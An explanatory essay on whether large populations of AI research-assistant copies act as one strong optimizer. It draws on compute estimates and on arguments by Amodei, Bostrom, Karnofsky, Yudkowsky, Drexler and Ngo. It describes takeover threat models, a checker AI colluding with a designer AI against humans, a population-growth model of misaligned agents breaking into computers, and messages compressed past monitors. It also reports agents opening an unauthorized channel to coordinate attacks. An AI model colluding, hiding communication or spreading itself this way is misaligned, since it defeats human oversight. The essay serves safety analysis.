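# Whether a very large population of AI research assistants is a strong optimizer

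## The scenario and the question it raises

An AI model such as GPT-5 or Claude is a large file of numbers, called weights. Finding good values for those numbers, which is called training, occupies a great deal of computing hardware for months. Running one copy of the finished model takes far less hardware, so a developer that has just finished training can run a very large number of copies at once. Each copy can work on its own problem or join others on a shared one. Since 2024, AI developers have described large numbers of very able copies as the way AI will first do research on a large scale, whereas older forecasts described a single brilliant machine. People disagree about whether these copies would behave like a staff of researchers or like one very powerful system.

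### Amodei's two statements of it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave the best-known description of the scenario in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that AI might do. He described "powerful AI" as a model, probably similar in form to present language models, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do whatever a remote worker can do with text, audio, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification when needed, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer.

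Two further properties distinguish the model from a very good employee. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, a figure Amodei matched to the size of the clusters (groups of linked chips) he expected by about 2027. The model also reads and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where it has to wait for the physical world or for slower software. The copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or together as human colleagues would, perhaps with some groups tuned for particular jobs. Amodei summarized this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The speed was already typical of existing models, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. Larger models run slower and newer chips run faster, and Amodei judged that the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out.

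Amodei thought the country could not do everything overnight, because experiments on cells and animals take time and some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. He guessed that major discoveries in biology would come ten times faster, which would mean 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, and he was very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one.

In January 2026 Amodei repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology* and turned to the dangers. He asked what a national security adviser should worry about if a literal country of geniuses appeared somewhere around 2027, with 50 million people each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. In his scenario, the country could take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) printed the passage among the essay's main warnings. Fortune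 (2026) paraphrased it more loosely as a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. The difference matters because Amodei was writing about 50 million actors, who could use their knowledge to act.

The "millions of instances" figure is an engineering claim that one can check against the supply of chips and electricity. Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses is a thought experiment, and he calls the analogy imperfect because the geniuses could be anything from perfectly obedient to quite alien in their motives. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to, and he treats whether it would choose to as the key question. A country of people chooses through elections, factions and arguments, but nobody yet knows what it would mean for a million copies of one model to choose something.

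### How many copies can run

The basic estimate is one division. Language models read and write in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of a word. If a cluster can produce $T$ tokens per second and one instance uses $r$ tokens per second, the cluster can run

$$N = \frac{T}{r}$$

instances. Neither number is easy to pin down for a model that does not exist yet.

*Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects estimates of how many copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do virtually any professional's work, could be run. One estimate is by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson assumed that training GPT-4 took about $3 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations over 115 days, so the hardware must perform about $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second. Producing one token takes about $10^{12}$ operations, so the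 same hardware can produce 3 million tokens per second. If a human-equivalent worker produces 10 tokens per second, OpenAI could run 300,000 copies. Davidson expected the number to rise with each generation, because the amount of training hardware grows faster than the computation needed to run the trained model.

These are Fermi estimates, rough calculations from guessed inputs, and their ranges are very wide. *How large of an army could you make*, an early attempt, used computation per second of human-level thought instead of tokens and estimated about a million copies in 2050, each running at 100 times human speed. The 80% interval around its figures spans a factor of a thousand to a million, depending on the year. Most of that spread comes from one input, the number of operations needed for each second of thought. The post assumed $10^{17}$, while Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk,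 had used $10^{14}$. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* recalled that Karnofsky's own estimate in 2022 was several hundred million copies running for about a year each.

*Counting AGIs* estimates that the AI workforce would be equivalent to between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of human professionals. The estimates vary widely even for the same year and hardware. For a model trained in 2027, one method assumes the computation needed to run a model stays constant and gives 125 million. Another assumes each copy uses as much computation as a human brain and gives about 450,000. Either figure falls a thousandfold if the model needs a thousand tokens where a person would need one.

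A later estimate starts from hardware that a company was actually running. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, uses 2025 data on OpenAI's chips and ChatGPT's message traffic to estimate that the company could produce around 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at about 380 words per minute, or some 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so this output would match that of 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may not be equivalent to a token of human thought. On software tasks that METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had timed with human programmers, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for each hour a person needed, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the computing power of the same hardware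 by the brain's supposed computing power gives only about 100,000.

The 7 million workers are counted only on tasks that the model could already do, and Epoch AI says explicitly that they could not fill 7 million jobs. The count assumed that OpenAI had chips equal to 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100s, but its hardware has grown since, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives about 1.7 million. That would raise the median to about 11 million if nothing else changed (arithmetic).

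Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second if they all served Kimi K2.6, a strong open model. The low figure is the relevant one for research agents, because it applies to requests with 128,000 tokens of context, and agents on long tasks carry a lot of context. Epoch AI assumed at least 35 tokens per second for each user, and dividing the low figure by that rate gives about 14 million simultaneous streams. Capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year. If that continues, the 14 million would pass 160 million by the end of 2027, and a company with a twentieth of the hardware could run about 8 million. These numbers make Amodei's "millions" look reasonable for a model of that size, but a model that met his definition might be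 much larger, and would then have fewer copies.

A more basic objection is that the training hardware may not be available. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that a developer who uses the training cluster to run copies has nowhere to train the next model. Its very rough guess is that 60% of a laboratory's computing goes to customers, 30% to training and 10% to experiments. AI researchers would have to compete for chips with the experiments they wanted to run. The article argues that it would make sense to run no copies if their ideas were no better than those of the best human researcher.

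Others think the usual counts are too low. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* argued that a company whose copies could do any remote job would outbid everyone else for rented chips, so the count should be based on most of the world's computing power rather than the amount used for one training run. A defender of the post replied that long contracts would slow this down. Another commenter suspected that the first really transformative system would need millions of copies working as a swarm to reach that level. If so, one such system would fill a cluster, and it would make little sense to ask how many a cluster can hold.

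### From copies to working time

A headcount understates what the copies could do, because software does not sleep and may run fast. One million instances at 10 times human speed, for all 168 hours of the week, set against a 40-hour week, do the work of

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \times \frac{168}{40} = 42{,}000{,}000$$

full-time workers, before any allowance for quality (arithmetic). At 100 times human speed it would be 420 million. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the world's largest employer at 2.1 million people, and the combined staff of the leading AI laboratories at around 10,000, not all of them researchers.

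Epoch AI's figure of 7 million already accounts for machines running around the clock, because it divides a full day of machine output by an eight-hour human day. Multiplying it by 168/40 would count the extra hours twice. Running more copies and running each copy faster also use the same hardware. Human thought at 380 words per minute is about 8 tokens per second, so the 35 tokens per second in Epoch AI's study of world capacity is roughly four times human speed. A developer who wanted ten times human speed would have to run fewer copies.

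Working hours are also not interchangeable in the way the multiplication implies. *How large of an army could you make* gives the example that a billion people with one second each could not solve an International Mathematical Olympiad problem, while one person with a billion seconds (about 31 years) probably could. Research builds on earlier research, so some of it has to happen in sequence. The scenario describes one million workers who each have the equivalent of 42 weeks, which is different from 42 million workers who each have one week.

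### The terms

An *instance*, or copy, of a model is one running process with its own context, the text available to it. Two people using ChatGPT at the same time talk to separate instances, and neither instance has access to the other conversation. An *agent* is an instance that uses tools and takes many steps towards a task. The *population* is all the instances of a model running at one time, whether or not they work together, such as all those handling conversations for one ChatGPT model at noon.

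A *team*, or collective, is a set of instances that work on one task and can exchange messages or files. For example, twenty agents that repair different parts of one program and send each other notes are a team. Most of today's instances serve separate customers, so any one team is a small part of the population. *Shared memory* is a message board, file store or archive that every member of the team can read and write, such as a folder where each of the twenty agents records what it has tried. The folder remains after an agent's run ends, so the next agent can start from it.

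A *bounded instance* has limits on its time, context, scope or how hard it searches for the best option. An example is an agent with two hours, access to one folder and an instruction to stop at the first repair that passes the tests. Limiting how hard an instance searches gives *mild optimization*, which means doing a task well enough without looking for the most extreme way to do it. A mild optimizer asked to make a program faster removes the obvious waste, cuts the running time by a fifth and stops.

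A *strong optimizer* is a system that reliably brings about outcomes that would be very improbable without it, across many kinds of obstacle. Researchers measure this improbability in bits, and one design for a mild optimizer, the quantilizer, limits it by choosing at random among the better options that a trusted source would produce. A thermostat is reliable in normal conditions, but it fails if someone leaves the front door open in winter. The Apollo programme fits the definition better. It landed people on the Moon six times, which would not have happened by chance, and it overcame obstacles in metallurgy, navigation and congressional budgets. The programme was made up of people with limited jobs, and no engineer at NASA was a strong optimizer in this sense.

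### Why anyone cares

The question matters in practice because it bears on a plan for making advanced AI safe. *How large of an army could you make* describes this plan as a popular strategy of building a human-level system with roughly today's training methods, copying it many times, and setting the copies to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. The hope is that many limited assistants can do very hard research, so that nobody has to build a single unlimited system before knowing how to make one safe. According to the post, aligned human-level copies would probably be enough, given their numbers and speed.

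The plan works only if the group can solve problems that human researchers have failed to solve while staying limited in whatever way made a single assistant acceptable. These requirements are in tension. If a million bounded assistants with a shared archive do what the unlimited system would have done, including the things that made people afraid to build it, then limiting each assistant has achieved little.

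One answer is that enough copies with shared memory and a shared task amount to one strong optimizer, however modest each copy is. Another is that an organization of bounded workers can stay bounded if its designers take care over who does what and who checks the work. Others doubt that numbers matter so much in either direction. They think more copies add speed but little ability, so a million copies would get stuck at the same point as one, only sooner.

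Much of this disagreement is about questions that experiments can test. It is unclear whether limits on each copy also limit the group, since different agents can take small, permitted steps that together produce a result no single agent could have achieved. It is also unclear whether results keep improving as a developer adds agents. If they level off at a few dozen, the calculation about 42 million workers matters much less. The last question is whether the copies pursue one goal. Their shared weights are a reason to expect that they do, but Amodei thinks theorists are wrong to assume that even a single model has one narrow goal, because models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they train on.

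## The view that many copies amount to one strong optimizer

The idea that a group's ability can come from its size and organization, as well as from the brilliance of its members, is older than language models.

### Three kinds of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three kinds of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. A *quality superintelligence* does intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans do things that other animals cannot. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many very general domains.

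That last comparison sets a high bar. The Lifeboat Foundation counts firms, academic communities and even humankind as familiar cases, since they solve problems by splitting them into parts that people can work on in parallel and check separately. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* gives a stricter reading. It describes corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence but says Bostrom reserved the word "superintelligence" for hypothetical groups far more powerful than any we have. The stricter reading fits Bostrom's text better, because he wrote that any present-day collective would have to be enhanced to a very great degree to qualify.

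According to Bostrom, a collective is especially good at tasks that split into parallel parts, and adding members or organizing them better can improve it. In *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace added that members have to communicate and that none of them works any faster for being in a group. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Grace thought a fast system could do at least as well as a comparable collective at anything. She considered a possible exception, that groups bring varied knowledge, but a single fast system could also try varied approaches one after another.

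Bostrom also thought that each kind of superintelligence could eventually build the others. A million research assistants might design a model that can think of things no human could, even if none of the assistants can. This is a concern for anyone who hopes that bounded assistants will stay bounded. But the assistants could do this only if the work of designing the better model can be divided into parts.

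### Winning by numbers

Many writers on AI risk had concentrated on a machine with what Bostrom called cognitive superpowers, which could hack, persuade and invent far better than people can. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that ordinary human ability would be enough if there were enough of it. His figure of several hundred million copies comes from a simple division. He assumed that training the first human-level system takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ per second, so the computation used for training could instead pay for

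$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

of work. Spread over one year, that is a staff more than a thousand times the size of Google's, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The running cost he chose was about a tenth of the central estimate in the forecast he drew on, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. With the central estimate the same division gives about 30 million copies (arithmetic), which is still more than ten times the personnel of the US armed forces.

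Karnofsky thought the initial population of copies could grow. Copies with the skills of software engineers and quantitative traders could earn money and rent more hardware, and they could research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. He compared them to a huge and growing set of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. He thought we would worry about those people even though none of them was a superhuman genius.

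He considered the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so a balance of power would hold. He answered that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans, provided that the AIs coordinate with each other. But he stipulated this coordination, taking as his premise that "for some weird reason" people consistently build AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He said only that there seem to be many ways they could coordinate, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other.

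His argument is about what a coordinated population could do, and it leaves open whether a population would coordinate. For a research team inside an AI company, that question is partly answered, because the developer wants the copies to cooperate and gives them a common task, a message channel and shared files. It is still uncertain whether they would ever use those things for some purpose other than the developer's.

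### What copies have that human organizations lack

An organization of people loses much of its members' ability because they arrive with different training, guard their work and eventually leave. Bostrom listed several advantages digital minds would have in this respect. Their owners could copy them at will, the copies could have well-aligned goals because they are copies, and some kinds of AI could share memories directly.

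Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a report produced mostly at Google DeepMind, that a developer can copy a system's memory state as well as its program, which they compare to copying a person's lifetime of experience along with their DNA. The developer could put one instance through a large amount of simulated practice, start thousands of copies of the resulting specialist, and halt them later without losing anything. Instances with the same weights can also share what they learn by averaging their gradient updates, the small corrections to the weights that training produces, so a lesson one instance learns becomes part of all of them. They caution that watching a recording of someone else's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn to make them.

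Commenters on LessWrong have argued about how far this sharing goes. One objected that adjusting a model for one task makes it slightly worse at others, so nobody could merge a million separately specialized copies back into a single model. Another pointed out that large training runs already combine updates from thousands of processors. He imagined copies that do ordinary work, send the few surprising cases to a central cluster and receive a revised model within hours. This answers the objection for copies doing related work, but the objection still partly applies to true specialists, because they gain ability by becoming different from one another.

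Copies also have no careers. Below Grace's summary, readers argued about why a vastly larger scientific community has not produced a matching number of great discoveries. One of them had counted significant advances on four different lists and estimated that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organization, because scientists cannot read, or even know about, most of what other scientists produce. Another described how a doctoral student usually needs a meaningful result within a limited time, so students who attempt something big and find nothing do not graduate. An AI instance has no degree to finish, so it can spend its whole run ruling out a dead end and write that down for the others. (A developer could bring careerism back by rewarding each instance only for its own successes.)

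A different commenter thought that earlier scientists had picked the easy discoveries. He had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The experiments in the first graphene paper were fairly simple, but within some years a publishable experiment meant stacking pristine layers of graphene and boron nitride, wiring them at exact points and destroying the surface underneath. If organization is the bottleneck, copies that can read the whole archive should remove it, and the commenter who blamed organization thought that fixing it would produce results similar to a fast singularity. If the remaining problems are just harder, the copies face the same difficulty that we do. One participant noted that the historical record is broadly consistent with either explanation.

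Copies also differ from human organizations in how they can communicate. A human chief executive cannot talk with every employee, so companies rely on layers of managers who summarize. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI in that job could talk to everyone, so a group of copies could gather information and plan centrally at a size where human organizations have to delegate.

They treat such groups as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with larger models, new kinds of algorithm, and AI that improves AI. By their standard, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and should finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. The instances might form what philosophers call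 a *group agent*, such as a fully automated corporation, with beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. People might design such a group, or it might grow out of a market in which agents buy and sell services.

Genewein and colleagues come close to endorsing the view when they consider the effect of quantity alone. They imagine millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster thanks to more and better-used computing power, and find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence. They are more careful about the mechanism, since more instances do not make any one model more intelligent and brute-force search fails in virtually every non-toy domain. Human groups also get part of their strength from members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether copies of one language model, given different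 instructions, can gain in the same way. Identical weights make it easier for copies to cooperate, but may also reduce what they gain from cooperating.

### When many agents behave as one

Karnofsky assumed coordination, and a developer can arrange it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claimed in 2022 that sufficiently capable agents would coordinate by themselves, even against the wishes of the people running them. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he wrote, "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". He was arguing against safety plans that use one AI to check another.

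In his example, one AI designs nanotechnology and another checks the designs. The designer's secret goal is to make as many staples as possible, and the checker's is to make as many paperclips as possible. The designer does not know what the checker values, but it can commit itself to share half the universe with any checker that lets its design through. If the checker can verify the commitment, it does better by approving the design than by reporting it. Each AI is pursuing its own goal, yet from the outside they act as a single agent against the humans.

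The argument needs several things to be true:

- Each agent has goals definite enough to bargain over.
- Each can reason about the other's code, or at least about a probability distribution over what that code might be.
- An agent can bind itself to a promise, and the other can verify that it has done so.
- Both expect more from the bargain than from honest service.

Yudkowsky says outright that the verification step excludes human-level intelligences, which is his reason for thinking that people could not join such a deal.

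A modestly superhuman model, somewhat better than the best human researchers, does not clearly meet any of these conditions and probably fails the one about verification. Its code is a huge file of numbers, and Yudkowsky complains in the same list that nobody has any idea what is going on inside such files. A model slightly better than our best researchers would presumably not understand them much better. Yudkowsky also gives a version without verified promises, in which the designer hides in its design a new superintelligence that will visibly divide the universe between itself and the checker. This does not help a modest model either, because the designer must already be able to build a superintelligence and the checker must be superhuman to recognize it.

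Copies of one model may not need a treaty to act as a single agent. An instance can guess how another would respond by considering how it would respond itself. The guess is rough because the other instance has a different context, and even the same context can produce different answers on different runs. Copies that share an aim also have nothing to negotiate. The claim that copies act as a single agent therefore depends mostly on whether they share an aim, which researchers can test in present models.

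Agents can cooperate under much weaker conditions than Yudkowsky's. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe an incident in which agents at OpenAI created a message board on the company's internal infrastructure, where they shared discoveries about vulnerabilities and coordinated unauthorized attacks on outside systems. As far as anyone has reported, they did this by posting messages. Such ordinary teamwork is much easier than a bargain between an AI that values staples and one that values paperclips, but it was enough for them to act together in a way their developer had not authorized.

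### A threshold in the size of the group

Crawley and Tanaka, of Harvard and NTT Research, ask when a population of misaligned agents would start to grow by itself. In their model, agents break into computers or steal access to AI services, then start more agents there. The central idea comes from ecology. In 1932 Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone, and ecologists later described species whose populations shrink below a certain size and grow above it.

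A member of the population, or unit, is an active AI system that can help to add more units. A controller and its subagents count as one unit when they act as one system. Suppose first that units work alone. In each round every unit makes one attempt, which succeeds with probability $q$ and then adds $\kappa$ units on average, while a fraction $\mu$ of existing units disappears because their budgets run out or someone shuts them down. With $\tau$ for the length of a round and $N$ for the number of units,

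$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu).$$

The population grows if $q$ exceeds $\mu/\kappa$ and shrinks otherwise. Its size doesn't affect which of these happens, because doubling $N$ doubles both the additions and the losses.

Now let all the units work on one joint attempt per round, which succeeds with probability $p(N)$ and then adds $\kappa$ units for every existing member. The equation keeps its form, with $p(N)$ in place of $q$:

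$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N\,[\kappa\, p(N) - \mu].$$

If $p(N)$ rises with $N$, the sign of the bracket can change as the group gets bigger.

To find out how $p(N)$ rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further step of depth resolves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, but multiplies the number of paths to explore by a factor $B$. Success therefore improves only with the logarithm of the work done. They then assume that $N$ units who pool their discoveries do $N$ times the useful work of one, which gives

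$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}.$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate that a laboratory measured with $N_{\text{ref}}$ agents, and $\beta$, the collaboration gain, is a number for how much a larger group helps. Setting $p(N)$ equal to $\mu/\kappa$, which they call $p_{\text{crit}}$, gives the population at which growth begins. In terms of the failure rates $f_{\text{ref}} = 1 - p_{\text{ref}}$ and $f_{\text{crit}} = 1 - p_{\text{crit}}$, it is

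$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{f_{\text{ref}}}{f_{\text{crit}}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In their worked example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time. Growth requires a 20% success rate, and $\beta$ is 0.035, so doubling the group removes only about 2.4% of the remaining failures. The threshold for growth is about 463 agents. Suppose that a success adds one unit per member and that a fifth of the units disappear each round. Sixteen agents then gain an average of 1.6 units per round and lose 3.2, while a thousand agents gain about 221 and lose 200 (calculated from the figures above). The agents in both groups are equally able, and the laboratory's test of 16 would have been accurate and reassuring.

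The result depends on useful work continuing to increase with the number of agents, at least until success passes the critical rate. Crawley and Tanaka try other assumptions in an appendix. If work grows as the group's size to the power 0.72, the threshold rises from 463 to about 1,700 agents. If work levels off because every result has to pass through one overloaded evaluator, there may be no threshold. With a levelling-off scale of 1,500 agents, every population shrinks unless $\beta$ exceeds about 0.026. If agents in large groups unavoidably interfere with each other's work, the population in Crawley and Tanaka's example grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,600 agents.

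Unlimited growth also requires that each success add units in proportion to the existing population. This is reasonable when a break-in gives access that every member can then use. But if a success adds a fixed number of units, $K$, for instance because the stolen server has limited room, gains can never exceed $K$ per round while losses keep rising with $N$. The population then cannot grow past $K/\mu$, however well its members cooperate. The model also leaves out defenders who notice a large population more easily than a small one.

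The threshold depends heavily on $\beta$, and nobody knows its value for the task in question. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to results that OpenAI published for 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of writing exploits for known software flaws, $\beta$ was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning each agent did. With the other numbers of the worked example unchanged, those values put the threshold between about 90 and 1,800 agents (arithmetic). On a test of difficult web searches, $\beta$ was higher, between 0.11 and 0.33. Each fit has only three data points, and they present the fits only as a check that the formula is not obviously wrong. They say the model does not establish whether any current population is near a threshold.

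A developer's research assistants multiply only when the developer pays for more of them, so the growth equation does not describe them directly. The formula for $p(N)$ is more relevant, because research is also often a search through branching options. But it supports the strong-optimizer view less than the figure of 463 might suggest. A strong optimizer has to be reliable, and the group in the example would need roughly 300 million agents to succeed half the time if $\beta$ is 0.035, or about a hundred if $\beta$ is 0.33 (arithmetic). The formula is therefore compatible with a swarm that is hardly better than a small team and with a formidable one, and we can only find out which by measuring large groups. Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to do this in controlled conditions, increase populations gradually and repeat the measurements for every new model, since a more capable agent lowers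 the threshold. They note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous fluid-flow problem, while its published group results on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16.

### Institutions, and the lesson of GPT-4

Few human institutions with thousands or millions of members behave like a single determined agent. Government ministries, for example, fight each other over budgets. Grace noticed that companies and governments are slow compared with the people in them. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, the company can respond no faster than the employee at the door, and any intelligence the company adds was built into its procedures months or years earlier. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists aggregation as one way groups outperform individuals, as when a large accounting firm gets through more work than one accountant could. Doing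 more work does not by itself make the firm a strong optimizer.

People who hold the single-optimizer view reply that institutions are slow and divided for reasons that mostly don't apply to copies, such as private ambition, slow speech and the years it takes to train a replacement. This is a good point, but removing causes of division does not supply a common purpose. Institutions have also never needed a common purpose to be powerful. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts in a system that was in effect more intelligent than he was, and who did not understand what that system did for the economy.

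Evans and colleagues use the example to argue against the idea of a single mind. They expect intelligence to grow as a city does, through billions of people and AI agents who specialize, disagree and check each other. They also think that policies to prevent a single giant mind may be aimed at a technology that will never exist. They cite their own finding that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, produce something like an argument among several points of view, and that encouraging this makes the answers more accurate. If they are right, disagreement is useful to a group, and copies that agreed about everything would make a poor research team. But a group can argue constantly about methods and still agree on its goal, as the engineers of the Apollo programme did. A million copies started on one problem also differ from a city's population, because the developer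 chooses one model for all of them and gives them their task.

The other common objection comes from the history of language models. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that OpenAI made GPT-4 by training a new model, not by running many copies of GPT-3 together. He considered GPT-4 more capable and more dangerous than ten copies of GPT-3, and thought that splitting a job among several limited AIs would probably be safer than giving it to one very capable AI.

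This is a problem for the formula above. With any positive $\beta$, success approaches certainty as the group grows, so enough copies of GPT-3 would eventually manage whatever GPT-4 can do. Few people would expect that. Some tasks need a step that no member of the group can take, or that no member would recognize as correct if another found it by chance, and adding members does not help with these tasks. The example is weaker evidence about models that can already do expert work and check it, because GPT-3 could not reliably carry out long tasks and ten is a very small group.

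Another commenter replied with a case in which the number of systems clearly matters. One human-level system might find an important unknown software flaw every couple of months. Thousands of faster ones, even if none were brilliant, could read the world's public code, find thousands of flaws and break into nearly everything. He added that we can't infer what goals the whole might pursue from knowing that each part is harmless or too weak to do harm. A third participant asked why a cluster of human-level minds would start cooperating. A team built to cooperate would do so partly because its developer told it to, but nobody in the exchange explained why such a team would turn to a goal of its own.

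## The view that an organization of bounded workers can stay bounded

Some writers on AI think that a team built to cooperate would have no goal of its own. On their view, a developer can build a very capable system out of workers with small jobs, and the people who assign those jobs still decide what the system is for.

### Services in place of a mind

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, gave the fullest version of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Writers on superintelligence had usually imagined a rational agent, which chooses whatever actions best serve its goals. This idea began as an idealized model of human decision makers. Drexler proposed looking instead at what AI systems do, which is provide services such as translating documents or testing programs. Some services develop new services, so AI can speed up the improvement of AI without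 any single system rewriting itself.

He called the result *comprehensive AI services*. In a 2018 talk at the effective altruism conference EA Global, he explained that he used "comprehensive" in place of the "general" in AGI because people who hear "AGI" think of an agent. In his view, agents are useful products, but progress does not depend on them.

A service stays bounded because its objective is bounded. Suppose a developer asks one service for a chip layout within six hours and a fixed computing budget, asks a second to simulate the heat and a third to look for faults, and then picks a layout. None of the three services could use next year's computing power to do its task. Many arguments about AI risk start from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Drexler replied that a system of any intelligence can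 have a goal with a deadline and a budget, and that such a goal gives it no reason to plan for power beyond them. He also thought that optimizing harder could make a system safer. If the objective penalizes resource use and side effects, a better optimizer uses fewer resources and has fewer side effects. This works only to the extent that the developer has penalized the right things.

Drexler also argued that a system of rational agents need not be a rational agent itself. For example, three voters with consistent preferences may, by majority vote, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But a group can be a strong optimizer without consistent preferences. The Apollo programme was one, although it had no utility function. Drexler's services would be one too, since they would reliably produce designs that nobody could have come up with otherwise, but he denies that their power has to serve a long-term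 plan held somewhere inside the system.

Drexler expected many specialized systems, but one general language model now translates, programs and answers medical questions. In 2023 he conceded that this significantly undercut his argument that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He still thought that developers could confine a general model to narrow roles. In the 2019 report, he also expected something like natural selection to make the system as a whole seek resources, much as a plant grows towards light without wanting anything, and he listed the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour among the subjects that need more study. There will also be demand for agents, because a person who wants a machine to make money without supervision will prefer one to a catalogue of services.

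### When many systems act as one

Workers with separate jobs could still decide to act together. Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently capable agents would. Drexler disputes this and lists circumstances that help or hinder such cooperation, which he calls collusion. The last column below applies his list to a research team of copies with shared memory.

| Acting as one is easier when | It is harder when | A team of copies with shared memory |
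|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part | Harder |
| The plan survives some refusals | One refusal ruins it | Depends on the plan |
| The systems have similar histories and objectives | Their histories and objectives differ | Easier, since they share weights |
| Any system can message any other | Information flows through few channels | Easier, since all read one archive |
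| They interact repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decides once and sees little | Easier on long projects |
| All of them know that these things hold | Each knows little about the others | Easier |

Four of the six conditions favour acting together, and a developer would choose those four because they make the team productive. Drexler recommends nearly the opposite: diverse systems, few channels and single decisions. He also recommends treating several copies of a model as one source of information. His argument is therefore little reassurance about a million copies sharing one archive, though it suggests that a developer could organize a large group differently.

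Having many workers may not make a conspiracy harder. One reader pointed out that dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough support. Drexler answered that defectors still make large conspiracies difficult.

Drexler considers Yudkowsky's claim an assertion with unstated assumptions, and he argues only that some arrangements prevent collusion. His argument is probably stronger for modestly superhuman assistants. Even his critics grant that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, though they doubt that such systems could do anything important enough to protect the world from stronger ones. The OpenAI agents that set up their own message board illustrate a simpler problem, which is that a developer may restrict the channels between copies and find that the copies have opened another.

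### A collective compared with one equally able system

Unlike Drexler's services, which differ from one another, a developer's research assistants would be interchangeable, and each could do the whole job. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, considered this case in *AGIs as collectives* (2020). He described a group whose members are each generally intelligent, may begin as identical copies and could have goals of any size. He compared the group with a single AI and, to make the comparison fair, assumed that this AI could do as much high-level work, such as scientific research, as all the members together.

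Ngo thought people might find the group easier to understand than a single network, because its members have to pass messages in a common language, while the parts of one network can exchange signals in whatever form training produced. A developer could help by limiting how much the members can send. Donald Hobson objected in a comment that agents with little bandwidth will compress their messages, and well-compressed text looks like noise to anyone who cannot decompress it.

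The group can also reorganize itself, since people can change the rules of a debate more easily than they can change their brains. But it is less efficient than a single larger mind, as Ngo thinks a person with a brain twice the size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. A group is also harder to train on a new objective than a single AI, because it is difficult to tell which member deserves credit for a result.

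Ngo leaned towards thinking the group would be less goal-directed than the single system, because its members may want different things. This reason is weak for copies of one model, which start with the same motives. He also thought a group could become more dangerous than its members. Competition between companies, for example, makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees, even though no company is hostile to them. He concluded that how a developer trains each member matters most, and that for a given training method it is unclear which kind of system to prefer.

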